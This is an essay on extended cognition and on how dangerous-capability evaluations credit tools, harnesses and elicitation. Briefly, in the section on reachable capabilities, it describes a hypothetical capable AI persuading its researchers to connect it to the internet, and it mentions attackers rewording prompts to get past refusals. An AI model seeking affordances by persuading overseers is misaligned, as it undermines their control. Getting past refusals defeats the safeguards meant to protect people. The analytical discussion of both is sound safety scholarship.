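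Most of the literature that applies these ideas to AI asks whether an AI system can extend a person's mind, with the person as Otto and the chatbot as the notebook. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that sensible use of a language model does not meet the condition of automatic endorsement, because models are often confident when they are wrong and a sensible user checks what they write. They conclude that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". They prefer the term "AI extenders", a notion from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold that does not require automatic endorsement.

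Whether a tool can extend an AI is a separate question from whether an AI can extend a person. When a tool extends an AI, the model takes Otto's place, and the interpreter or document store takes the notebook's. The answers can differ even for a single product. An accountant who checks every figure from a chatbot is not extended by it in the strict sense, but the chatbot's model may accept every result from its interpreter.

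Putting a language model in Otto's place raises a further difficulty, because many people doubt that a model has a mind at all. With Otto, everyone agrees that he thinks and has beliefs, and the dispute is only about where his mind stops. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, suggest that anyone who doubts that models have minds should replace "cognitive" with "computational" and ask whether the model's computing extends into its surroundings. This makes the thesis much easier to accept but leaves much less to dispute, since even the strictest sceptic agrees that Python computes the product and that the model's final answer depends on it.

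### Three tools and four conditions

The conditions give different results for a code interpreter, a private store of documents and the open web:

| Condition | Code interpreter | Private document store | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Met if developers leave it on and the model habitually uses it | Met if the harness always connects it | Partly met: the connection may be constant, but pages change and disappear |
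| Easy access | Met: one line of code is enough | Depends on whether the search finds the right passage | Depends on the search and on whether the page will open |
| Automatic endorsement | Usually reasonable, because Python does what the code specifies | Reasonable for reliable notes, less so for unchecked files | Unwise, because pages contradict one another |
| Past endorsement | Does not apply: the result is new | Met in a sense if the system wrote the notes itself | Not met |

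The private store comes closest to Otto's notebook. A network retains nothing from one use to the next, so it is always in something like Otto's position. Van Duijn and colleagues also compare the notebook to the logs and facts that a harness stores and retrieves. But much depends on who wrote the entries. If the system recorded them during earlier work, their history is roughly like that of Otto's entries, leaving aside whether a model can consciously accept anything. If a company uploaded ten thousand contracts last night, the store is more like a guidebook. Clark and Chalmers say they would be much less willing to credit Otto with a standing belief because of a guidebook he consulted once.

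Clark and Chalmers also thought that the internet would probably fail several of their conditions, except perhaps for someone unusually skilled with it, reliant on it and trusting of it. A model that accepted every web page as true would come closer to meeting them but would give worse answers.

Automatic endorsement raises a similar problem for the interpreter. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, a model that repeated a wrong multiplication result from its interpreter would be more closely joined to the interpreter than a model that objected, but it would also seem to be merely reporting the interpreter's output. The conditions measure how much one component relies on another, and a component can rely completely on something it doesn't understand.

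### Retrieval and the case of Digital Andy

Smart and colleagues built a system called Digital Andy to test the comparison with Otto. They took 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, and divided them into 7,931 paragraphs and, separately, into 1,086 longer sections. One model turned each piece into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar numbers for pieces with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, an application converts it in the same way, finds the closest 20 paragraphs or 5 sections, and puts them into a prompt for a second model, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2023, with an instruction to answer as Clark. Digital Andy can answer questions about Clark's philosophy although nobody retrained GPT-3.5 on his work.

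They asked 20 questions with and without retrieval. With its default prompt and no retrieval, GPT-3.5 failed to recognize "wideware", a term Clark uses, and treated "Who is Otto?" as a question about a German name. Retrieval corrected both answers. On a separate question about Clark's cat, Lolo, only the search through paragraphs found the relevant passage.

When Smart and colleagues switched retrieval off but still told the model to impersonate Clark, it unexpectedly answered correctly about wideware and Otto, so its training data must have included Clark's ideas. Otto, by contrast, presumably has no usable memory of the address. The researchers call this the redundancy problem and think it can be solved. Inga could use a notebook even though she remembers the address, and someone who can multiply 777 by 999 mentally may still use pen and paper. Having another method available doesn't change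 which method a person used. By the same reasoning, a model that could write out a long multiplication but calls Python instead is still relying on Python.

Redundancy matters only if the model ignores what it retrieves. There was some evidence that GPT-3.5 used what it retrieved. It connected the "dark room problem" to Clark's work on prediction in the brain only when it had retrieval.

The agency problem proved harder. Otto decides to open his notebook, but Digital Andy's model does not decide to search. The application receives the question, runs the search, calls the model and collects its reply. Smart and colleagues ask why the application should count as an extension of the model rather than the reverse. They conclude that Digital Andy is probably not an extended AI system, although in a footnote they attribute this view to the lead author and add that the three of them disagree about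 how much the problem matters.

They expect the problem to disappear in systems where the model itself starts the search. One design uses the probabilities that the model gives to its own words as a measure of confidence, and triggers retrieval when confidence is low. They also discuss models that call Wolfram's mathematical software. A model that writes a request for Python is like Otto in that it starts the process.

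But tool calls remove only part of the difficulty. Smart and colleagues also object that everything in Digital Andy begins and ends with the application, and that retrieved text reaches the model only through it. An ordinary tool call likewise begins and ends with the harness, so if passing through other software disqualifies Digital Andy, it should also count against a model with an interpreter. If only the decision to consult the tool matters, the model with an interpreter passes, but so would a model that requested help with every question.

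### The extended-cognition reading of an index

Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, goes further than Smart and colleagues. He argues that a model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system from the model alone, not the same one with a tool. He starts with how many pages a model must read to find one item. If the N pages are unordered, it must read (N + 1)/2 of them on average. If an index divides the pages into b groups, each of those into b more, and so on, the model needs at most about log_b N + 1 reads. With a million pages and b = 100, that means 4 reads instead of about 500,000.

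Mainen tested this by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, look up random four-letter codes. With 500 codes on 50 pages, it typically read 21 pages when they were in random order and one page when it had a table of contents. He then gave it a table whose entries pointed to the wrong pages, and accuracy fell from 94 to 58 per cent. This is rather like Twin Otto's notebook, in that the model stayed the same but its behaviour changed when the outside record did.

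Mainen adds the condition that the model must actually consult the store. It sometimes failed to do so when the pages contained encyclopaedia facts instead of codes. With 200 facts and a two-level index, accuracy was 27 per cent, and 22 of 30 attempts used up their 100,000-token allowance. Mainen attributes this to the model recognising the topics and continuing to generate answers from what it had learned in training. In his view, a model that does not consult its index is a closed system rather than an extended one.

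Familiar content can't be the whole explanation, because the same model scored 100 per cent on the same number of encyclopaedia facts when it had a single table of contents. The problem seems to arise only when familiar content is combined with the extra step. Mainen repeated his tests on the newer GPT-5.4 only with random codes, so the problem may also be limited to weak models.

The mathematics supports a more limited conclusion than Mainen draws. It shows that a model and an index can together do what the model could not practically do alone. But an index gives the same advantage to a simple program that looks up keys, and few people would call that program and its index a cognitive system. Mainen's practical advice also fits awkwardly with the comparison to Otto. He recommends that language models build indexes and that ordinary software follow them, which would give back to the software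 some of the control that Digital Andy's model lacked.

### Whether a pencil can think

"The Extended Mind" has drawn objections ever since, and Menary (2010) collected some of the main responses in a book named after the essay, *The Extended Mind*. In the most quoted objection, the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that something is part of a thinking process because it interacts closely with that process. They mock the inference by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answering that it was coupled to a mathematician. They also give the example of a thermostat, whose metal strip bends in response to the temperature of a room, although the bending does not spread into the room.

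Clark replies that he never claimed the pencil thinks. No single neuron thinks either, but neurons are parts of a system that does. On his account, close interaction is only part of the evidence that something belongs to such a system, and the rest is the role it plays there. This answers the joke but doesn't meet the underlying demand for a way to tell the parts of a thinking system from the things it merely uses.

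Adams and Aizawa argue that the states involved in thinking have meaning in themselves, while ink on paper has meaning only because people have agreed on what the marks stand for. By that test, Otto's notebook is outside his mind. Clark objects that people can picture conventional diagrams and symbols in their heads while reasoning, and nobody denies that they are thinking.

The test gives sceptics about tools less support than it seems to. Python's digits get their meaning from people, but a critic of language models would say the same of the network's states. If so, the test excludes both the model and the Python interpreter, and it gives no reason to credit the model for long multiplication in its own words but not for multiplication done in Python. Someone who thinks the network's states have meaning of their own could use the test to credit the network's work and not the tool's, but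 would first have to establish that claim, which is part of a larger argument about machine understanding.

### Depending on a tool without including it

Robert Rupert accepts nearly all the facts that Clark and Chalmers cite but rejects their conclusion. He defends what he calls embedded cognition, the view that thinking takes place inside the organism but depends heavily on things outside it. On this view, Otto's notebook is a tool his mind uses rather than part of his mind. Rupert argues that this view fits the evidence equally well and requires less change to psychology, because psychologists need to study the same person across many settings, with and without particular aids.

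He adds that notebooks and human memory differ in detail. People remember a pair of words better, for instance, if they made up the link between them than if somebody else supplied it. Old associations can also interfere with new ones, so that learning a second partner for a word is harder than learning the first. Notebooks show neither effect. Clark replies that parity never required such a close match, since we would still say a Martian had memories even if its memory had none of these human quirks.

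Rupert's view fits how companies use language models. The same network may appear in one product with Python, in another with web search and in a third with no tools. Because his view treats the network as what lasts and the tools as its changing surroundings, it can explain what carries over from one product to another, whereas an account that treats each product as a separate mind needs a new explanation for each.

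Clark and Chalmers's strongest answer appeals to simplicity. Otto relies on his notebook so constantly that mentioning it in every explanation of what he does would be pointless, just as it would be pointless to explain Inga's trip by describing her beliefs about her own memory. This is a reasonable argument for a product whose interpreter never changes and hardly ever fails. It is weaker for a product whose search tool is sometimes unavailable. If the tool was down on Tuesday, an engineer has to mention it to explain why that day's answers were worse than Monday's.

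Followers of Rupert and followers of Clark would make the same predictions on most questions about behaviour. For example, they would agree on what a model will score with Python and what it will score without it. They disagree about which description explains more, so an experiment that only counts correct answers cannot settle the disagreement.

### How far a system might spread

Critics object that if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, the telephone directory, the public library and the whole web could be too. Philosophers call this problem cognitive bloat. Requiring past endorsement would prevent much of it, because Otto never accepted the contents of the directory, but Clark and Chalmers doubt that belief requires this. Without that condition, a person who always had a search engine available and always trusted it would already believe the contents of pages they had never read.

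The result is even stranger for an AI system, because a model with web search would count as knowing whatever was on the pages it would find and trust, including pages that contradict one another. There is also no obvious reason to exclude the user, who contributes to the result by typing the question, rewording it after a poor answer and choosing among the replies. By the parity principle, the case for counting the user as part of the thinking is stronger than the case for counting a calculator.

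Trott suggests asking what belongs to a particular cognitive system at a particular time, instead of what belongs to somebody's mind. On this view, a person at a computer forms a temporary system that need not include all of the computer, or even all of the person. This keeps the system to a sensible size, but it describes only one occasion. People who ask about a capability want to know about future occasions, so they still have to decide which tools will be available then.

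### Finding the position of a ship

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes how the crew of a United States Navy helicopter carrier found the ship's position every few minutes when it was near land. Sailors on either side of the ship, with no chart in front of them, sighted landmarks through an instrument and reported each landmark's bearing (compass direction) by telephone. Another sailor told them when to take each bearing and wrote the numbers in a log. A plotter, who did not need to see the landmarks, drew each bearing as a line on a chart, and the ship was where three lines met.

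The team could therefore work faster than any member could have alone. Hutchins treats the crew, the instruments and the chart as one cognitive system whose abilities differ from those of any person in it. His view requires only that information moves through the ship and changes form in ways that produce an answer, not that the ship has a mind.

His most striking example is a breakdown. As the ship was entering harbour, it lost the gyrocompass that had let the sailors read true bearings directly. The team now had to calculate each one from a magnetic compass:

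true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

Deviation corrects for the ship's magnetism, variation corrects for the difference between magnetic and true north, and the relative bearing is the landmark's direction measured from the bow. With a heading of 40 degrees, corrections of 2 and 14 degrees, and a relative bearing of 90 degrees, the true bearing is the sum, 146 degrees. At first the men made mistakes and got in each other's way. After a few dozen bearings, two of them were dividing up the arithmetic in an efficient way that nobody had planned.

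Van Duijn and colleagues report a comparable change with language models in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once developers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. A description of the models alone would leave out this improvement.

Hutchins's case is better evidence for system-level abilities than Otto's, because it doesn't rest on intuitions about the word "belief". It also shows that a captain can know the team is able to find the ship's position without knowing which sailors could do another's job.

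### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 Searle considered and rejected the idea that a whole system might understand what its parts do not. He imagined himself alone in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese symbols, giving answers as good as a native speaker's while understanding none of them. He concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding.

According to the systems reply to Searle, the man in the Chinese room is only one component, like a processor in a computer. If anything understands Chinese, it is the system made up of the man, the rule book and his working papers. Hutchins similarly regards the room as a clear case of a system whose cognitive properties differ from those of the person inside.

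Searle replies that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, doing everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand either, because there is nothing in it that is not in him.

Defenders of the systems reply argue that this last step doesn't follow. A computer can run a chess program inside another program that cannot play chess. In the same way, the memorised rules might support an understanding of Chinese that the man lacks, even though it depends on his brain. Few people find this natural, because we are not used to finding two minds in one head. But Searle has to rule it out, and he can't do that by citing the man's honest report that he doesn't understand Chinese, because the report comes from the man and not from the system.

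Searle's rejoinder is awkward for sceptics who object to tools. Apple's team cited the Chinese room in explaining why it gave its models no code interpreter. But Searle moves the rule book into the man's head to show that its location makes no difference, and defenders of the extended mind agree that location is irrelevant. If he is right, a network that multiplied in its own weights would understand no more than one that called Python. His argument is a reason to deny understanding to both, so it can't justify crediting only one.

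Tools might supply a link between words and things, which sceptics have long asked for and Searle's Chinese room lacks. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an agent which deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete". However, the feedback mostly reaches the model as more text. Searle gave a similar answer to the suggestion that the room should control a robot, arguing that signals from a camera would be more symbols for the man inside to look up.

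Searle grants from the start that the room can answer questions in Chinese. His argument is about whether it understands Chinese, so it doesn't apply to someone who claims only that a system with Python can multiply.

### Which part did the difficult work

Wheeler formulates the extended-mind thesis as a claim about where the mind's physical mechanisms are, namely that they sometimes extend beyond skull and skin. Clark and Chalmers add that when we use the world to think, credit should be spread over the world too, but their conditions for an extended mind don't specify how to divide it. This is easy to overlook in Otto's case because finding an address is equally easy in a notebook and in memory.

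Tower of Hanoi shows the omission more clearly. Suppose that in one system the model writes the seven-line program and Python runs it, while in another the model only enters the number of disks into a tool called `solve_hanoi`, which the developers supplied. Both tools are always on, easy to use and trusted, so the conditions give no basis for distinguishing the two systems. Both systems print the same correct list of moves, so someone who only wants the puzzle solved has no reason to prefer either. But the method came from the model only in the first system, since a programmer wrote `solve_hanoi`. If the developers replaced the model with a much weaker one that could still copy a number into a request, the system with `solve_hanoi` would keep its perfect score.

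## Why assessments of dangerous capabilities count tools

AI companies and outside testers assess new models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The results help a company decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. Assessors therefore want to know what could happen once people have the model. For their purposes, a model that writes its own Tower of Hanoi program and one that calls `solve_hanoi` are equally capable.

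An assessor who tests a model without tools could miss most of what it can do with them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that other researchers built from several copies of GPT-4 and a laboratory robot. Given a short instruction, such as to synthesise ibuprofen, the system could search the web, work out a procedure and write the code that ran the robot, whereas GPT-4 alone could only have written about ibuprofen.

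A malicious user also has no reason to make the model succeed unaided, as the sceptics demand. Someone who wants to break into a network will give the model whatever tools help, and if the company sells it with a code interpreter and web search, even an unskilled attacker has those from the start. A test without tools would therefore examine the model under conditions that few attackers would choose.

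The two possible mistakes also do very different amounts of harm. If assessors overstate a danger, a company delays a product or blocks some harmless requests. If they miss one, people may die, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. Suppose a missed danger does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary safeguard, and the model is dangerous with probability p. Counting the harm of an unnecessary safeguard as 1, the expected harm is 100p without the safeguard and 1 − p with it, so the safeguard is worth having whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The ratio of 100 is invented, but any large ratio has a similar effect, so a company may have good reason to add safeguards to a model that is probably harmless. A researcher who only wants to know whether a model understands arithmetic has no comparable reason to prefer one mistake to the other.

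### When a failed test is reassuring

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. A success is informative even if that effort was small, because a model that breaks into a test network with a crude harness has shown that it can. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the harness may have cut its output short or described a tool badly, or the model may have refused. Refusals are weak evidence of inability, since attackers look for wordings that get around them.

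An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose assessors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model can carry out some dangerous task. A weak test would reveal the ability in 30 per cent of the cases where it exists, and a strong test in 95 per cent. Neither ever reports an ability that isn't there. If the model fails, the remaining probability that it has the ability is:

weak test: (0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) = 7.2 per cent

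strong test: (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) = 0.6 per cent

With the costs above, the company should still add safeguards after the model fails the weak test but could do without them after it fails the strong one. In practice, assessors don't know these detection rates, because measuring them would require knowing which abilities a test had missed.

Companies sometimes run weak tests. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best (Anthropic 2026). The company judged that the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. But both techniques are simpler than building a good set of tools, so when a model fails a test, an outsider can't assume that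 the testers put in much effort.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

"Can an AI system do this?" may refer to what the system can do now, what it could do after obtaining more resources, or what it could do if somebody gave it everything it needed. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) names each of these and defines them in terms of the system's affordances, meaning resources such as an internet connection.

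- Absolute capabilities are everything that a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot whose files are in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, although it can't do so until somebody loads it onto a running computer.
- Contextual capabilities are what a system could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system may know how to browse the web, but without an internet connection browsing is not among its contextual capabilities.
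- Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones and add whatever the system could do with affordances that it could obtain from its present position. GPT-4, in the example that Sharkey and colleagues give, may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but with a web browser it could find a calculator and add them there.

A "system" here means a model together with its standing prompts and any document store, while interpreters and browsers count as affordances. Giving a system a new tool therefore expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but doesn't change its absolute ones. For example, a model may be unable to work out 48,271 × 90,653 but able to write the line of Python that does. Returning the right product is an absolute capability of that model even with no interpreter connected, and it also becomes a contextual capability once a developer connects one. If the model has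 only a browser, returning the product is a reachable capability, provided the model can find a website that runs code.

Reachable capabilities are a particular concern for assessors because the system itself may act to gain them. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system that can interact with the world only through a text terminal used by researchers. It can do little directly, but it might persuade the researchers to connect it to the internet. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before any change in a system's affordances, such as a new tool, a new harness or a wider release. A company that tested its chatbot without web search would have to test it again before switching search on, even though the neural network had not changed.

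These definitions don't settle the dispute about tools. Despite its name, absolute capability is nearly the opposite of the ability that sceptics look for inside the network, because its definition allows any hypothetical affordance. Even a weak model that could use `solve_hanoi` therefore has the absolute capability to produce a Tower of Hanoi solution of any size. Sceptics want to measure something closer to a contextual capability in a setting with no tools.

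The boundary between a system and its affordances also has odd results. A manual changes the system's absolute capabilities if a developer adds it to a private document store, but only the system's reachable capabilities if it appears on a public website. This difference hardly matters for safety, since an assessor would want to know about the manual in both cases.

A more practical problem is how to show that a system lacks a capability. Sharkey and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can show that a system has an absolute capability but can't conclusively show that it lacks one. They hope that researchers will eventually be able to look inside a network, see that it has no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and predict that it could not explain how to make a biological weapon. But that prediction would be safe only for a system without web search. A system with search might find the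 missing information, and its ability to understand and combine what it found would matter more than the knowledge stored in the network.

### How much extra training a tool is worth

Tools can improve performance on one test by ten percentage points and on another by a factor of two, which makes their benefits hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common measure in 2023, the compute-equivalent gain. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The measure expresses the benefit of an improvement made after the main training as the extra training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount:

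1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the tool.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute C, with the tool.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the tool would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

If giving a model a calculator improves its score on a maths test as much as training it with five times the compute would, the gain on that test is 5. A gain of 1 means the tool made no difference.

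Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and drew on the results of earlier papers. They often had only a minimum, obtained by finding a larger model that a smaller model with tools had beaten. Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights, trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on several tests. They put Toolformer's training at about 1.5 × 10²² operations and GPT-3's at 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 20 times as many, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Their figures for tools were:

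| Improvement | Test | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's five tools | Factual knowledge, maths, questions about dates | More than 20 |
| Toolformer's five tools | Question answering | More than 7 |
| Toolformer's five tools | Translation | About 1 |
| WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a web browser | Long answers to questions | About 13 |
| WebGPT with best-of-N | TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | More than 220 |
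| Retrieval from a large text database | Predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles | About 43 |
| Retrieval from a large text database | Two other language tests | Almost none |

The translation result shows that having a tool is not enough, since Toolformer translated no better with a translator. Neither WebGPT figure isolates the browser's effect. The 13 comes from giving models that already had the browser eight times as many human demonstrations of how to use it, which helped more than making the network 13 times larger, so it measures the effect of practice. The 220 reflects the combined effect of the browser and best-of-N.

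These numbers don't apply to tools in general. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and a calculator improves only a narrow range of tasks, whereas extra training usually improves many. The measure also fails in the cases that worry assessors most. A language model without tools can't run a laboratory robot at all, so there is no baseline score for calculating a ratio. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no figure for the chemistry system.

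Davidson and colleagues' point about cost will probably hold for longer than their individual estimates. Teaching a model to use these tools took between about 0.01 and 3.3 per cent of the compute used in its original training. They cite an estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost 50 million dollars. At that price, Toolformer's share of roughly 0.1 per cent would be 50,000 dollars, not counting salaries. Many more people can afford that than can afford to train a frontier model, and they can teach a model to use tools after the company has finished its tests. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures take effect before a model reaches the level that assessors consider dangerous.

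Anthropic tried something like this in its 2023 policy, which specified a sixfold buffer to allow for a gap between the models it tested and the level of concern. On the figures above, a single set of tools could use up a sixfold margin in training compute for one kind of task. Anthropic dropped the fixed number in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was not yet advanced enough to predict confidently how large a buffer should be.

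### What the published frameworks require

Company and regulatory texts on testing for dangerous capabilities differ in how much they specify about tools. Anthropic's has become less specific over time. Its first policy, in 2023, required testers to use 1 per cent of compute for elicitation. The 2024 version instead required them to match the efforts that potential adversaries would make. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold unless there were surprising advances in "widely accessible post-training enhancements", a category that includes tools. If it could not show this, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold. Six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation required a new assessment, even if the network had not changed.

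Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish regular reports on what it finds. The main text has no rule about which tools testers should attach or how hard they should try. Anthropic said in 2024 that it removed detailed methods because new research can make them outdated, which is plausible when harnesses change every few months. But a general promise is harder for outsiders to check, and they must now read the individual reports to find out whether a model had a realistic set of tools.

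The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more explicit about harnesses. In it, the company commits to approximating what an adversary could get out of a model, using the best available harnesses and a version of the model that rarely refuses. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, the company treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. A low score is therefore provisional, because a better harness could produce a higher one.

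The framework also affects what OpenAI has to establish before it acts. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI did not have to prove that Astra had them. The two possible mistakes are not equally harmful, so the wording puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is safe. OpenAI may since have changed its rules on elicitation, because eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported later that month that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

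Companies can sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to keep the risk of under-elicitation low, for instance by adjusting the tools, harness and computing power that a model has during a test. Their tests must at least match what the relevant malicious users could do and include the tools that the model is likely to have in ordinary use. The second requirement is useful because a model can cause harm even without a malicious user. For example, an office assistant that can send emails and delete files could do damage by mistake, and a test without those tools would not reveal this risk.

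*Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024), from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, advises testers to read the records of failed attempts and identify spurious failures, meaning those that a modest amount of further work would remove. A model that works out the right command but sends it in the wrong format has failed spuriously, since anyone determined to use the model would fix the format. Persistent confusion about what to do next is better evidence of a real limit. This gives testers a practical way to pursue strong elicitation, although deciding which failures are easy to fix still takes judgement.

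### Results that carry the model's name

METR is also known for measuring models' time horizons. It collects software and research tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For example, a model with a five-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take an expert five hours. During these tests, METR's harness lets the model run commands and code on a computer. METR nevertheless publishes each horizon under the model's name, and news reports repeat it as a fact about that model.

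Assessments commonly credit tool-assisted results to the model. A chart in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, plots benchmark scores by model. Only the caption mentions that some of the newer models, including OpenAI's o3, had benefited from improved harnesses and from more computing power while answering.

The short label is harmless if every model in a comparison has the same harness and the reader knows roughly what it includes. METR's choice of tools also suits its purpose, since almost all programmers can run code while they work. But a horizon measures the network and its harness together, and a reader who took it as the length of task the network could complete by writing text alone would expect far too much.

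### Uplift over the internet

A dangerous answer from an AI system may add little risk if the same answer is on the first page of a web search. Assessors therefore also measure uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI system than with the resources they already have. Anthropic's current policy defines its two weapons thresholds in terms of uplift. The lower threshold covers systems that could "significantly help" people who have basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

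Hong and colleagues (February 2026) measured uplift directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, which attempted the same practical biology tasks. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

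These percentages represent about four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group, so the trial gives no reason to think that AI made novices worse. It doesn't rule out a benefit either. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as with the internet alone, chance could easily have explained the difference. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is weak evidence about small improvements, and it provides very little evidence about newer models or more experienced users.

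Unlike a test of the AI system alone, an uplift study tests people using the system against a comparison group that has tools but not the system. If a chatbot with web search only passes on what the person would have found anyway, its uplift is zero even if all its answers are correct. Counting only those correct answers would overstate how much the chatbot had changed what people could do.

The result depends on which resources people are assumed to have already. Suppose each new model makes some dangerous project 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the previous model did. If assessors compare each model only with the one before, none of five successive models looks alarming, but together they multiply the chance of success by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7. Anthropic avoids this problem in its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, by using a fixed baseline, such as a world where the best AI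 models were those of 2023. Assessors consider whether a well-funded team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

### Crediting the wrong component

One objection to counting tools is that the results may not describe the model alone. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, found that evaluations of offensive cyber ability can credit a model with capability that belongs to the system around it. A reader who attributes such a result to the model could overestimate what it would do in another harness.

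Assessors can accept this and still defend their method. They are trying to prevent harm, and an attack is just as harmful to its victim if the harness contributed more than the model. If dangerous people have the harness or could build it, the test should cover the model and harness together. Removing the tools to score the model more fairly would measure what the network can do alone, but not the danger.

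This reply is convincing when the decision is about a whole product, such as whether to release a chatbot with web search, but less so when it is about the model alone. If a harness works almost as well with a weak model that anyone can download, withholding a stronger model will do little to stop an attacker. To find out, assessors would have to run the same harness with the weaker model, or remove components one at a time and measure how far performance falls.

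The greater harm from underestimating a danger doesn't justify giving a model every conceivable tool. If testers supply a specialised program that performs the dangerous task by itself, nearly every model will pass, and the results won't show which models need safeguards. Testers need a harness that a real attacker could plausibly obtain, with some allowance for later improvements. The EU code and OpenAI's framework both use the likely attacker as the standard. Testers have to partly forecast how good that attacker's harness will be a year after release, because testing the model can't show this.

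## The view that using tools well is the model's own ability

The view that using tools well is the model's own ability falls between counting only unaided success and crediting the whole system. It starts from the fact that two models can get very different results with the same harness and interpreter. The tools can't explain the difference, so the models must contribute something of their own. Supporters agree that the calculator does the sum, but they count recognizing when a sum is needed, stating it correctly and judging the result as the model's own abilities.

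Suppose a company asks what 48,271 chairs will cost at £906.53 each. The question doesn't mention multiplication, so the model has to:

1. recognise that the answer requires a calculation it may get wrong unaided;
2. choose a suitable tool, here a code interpreter and not a web search;
3. state the problem in a form the tool accepts, such as `48271 * 906.53`;
4. judge whether the result, 43,759,109.63, answers the question, and report it in pounds.

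If the model entered the price in pence and forgot to convert the total, the interpreter would return 4,375,910,963 without warning. The multiplication would be right, but the answer would be a hundred times too large, and the model could catch the mistake only at the last step. *ToLeaP* (2025), a study of how well language models learn to use tools, describes how recent research similarly divides tool use into planning the task, selecting a tool, calling it and writing the response.

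Toolformer, the 2023 model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, was an early attempt to teach these steps. Its developers had a language model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text. They ran the calls, kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the text with those calls included. For example, in the sentence "66 of 240 patients, or 27.5 per cent, recovered", a calculator call for 66 ÷ 240 would help to predict "27.5". According to *From Proof to Program*, this work showed that models can learn when and how to call tools. But because the training text mostly contained helpful results, the model got little practice in rejecting bad ones.

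### GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter

The computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, recorded failures at every step. They wrote 105 original problems in maths and science and gave them to GPT-4 with each of two tools. Wolfram Alpha is an online service that does mathematics and looks up scientific data, and Code Interpreter runs Python. Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI at the time. In a follow-up, Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave the same problems to a later OpenAI model. The scores were:

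| Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 numerical problems with arbitrary details | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| 53 problems that need no calculation | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| 20 numerical problems of more natural interest | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |

Random guessing would have scored about 22.6 on the 53 problems without calculation. These are some of GPT-4's failures, by step:

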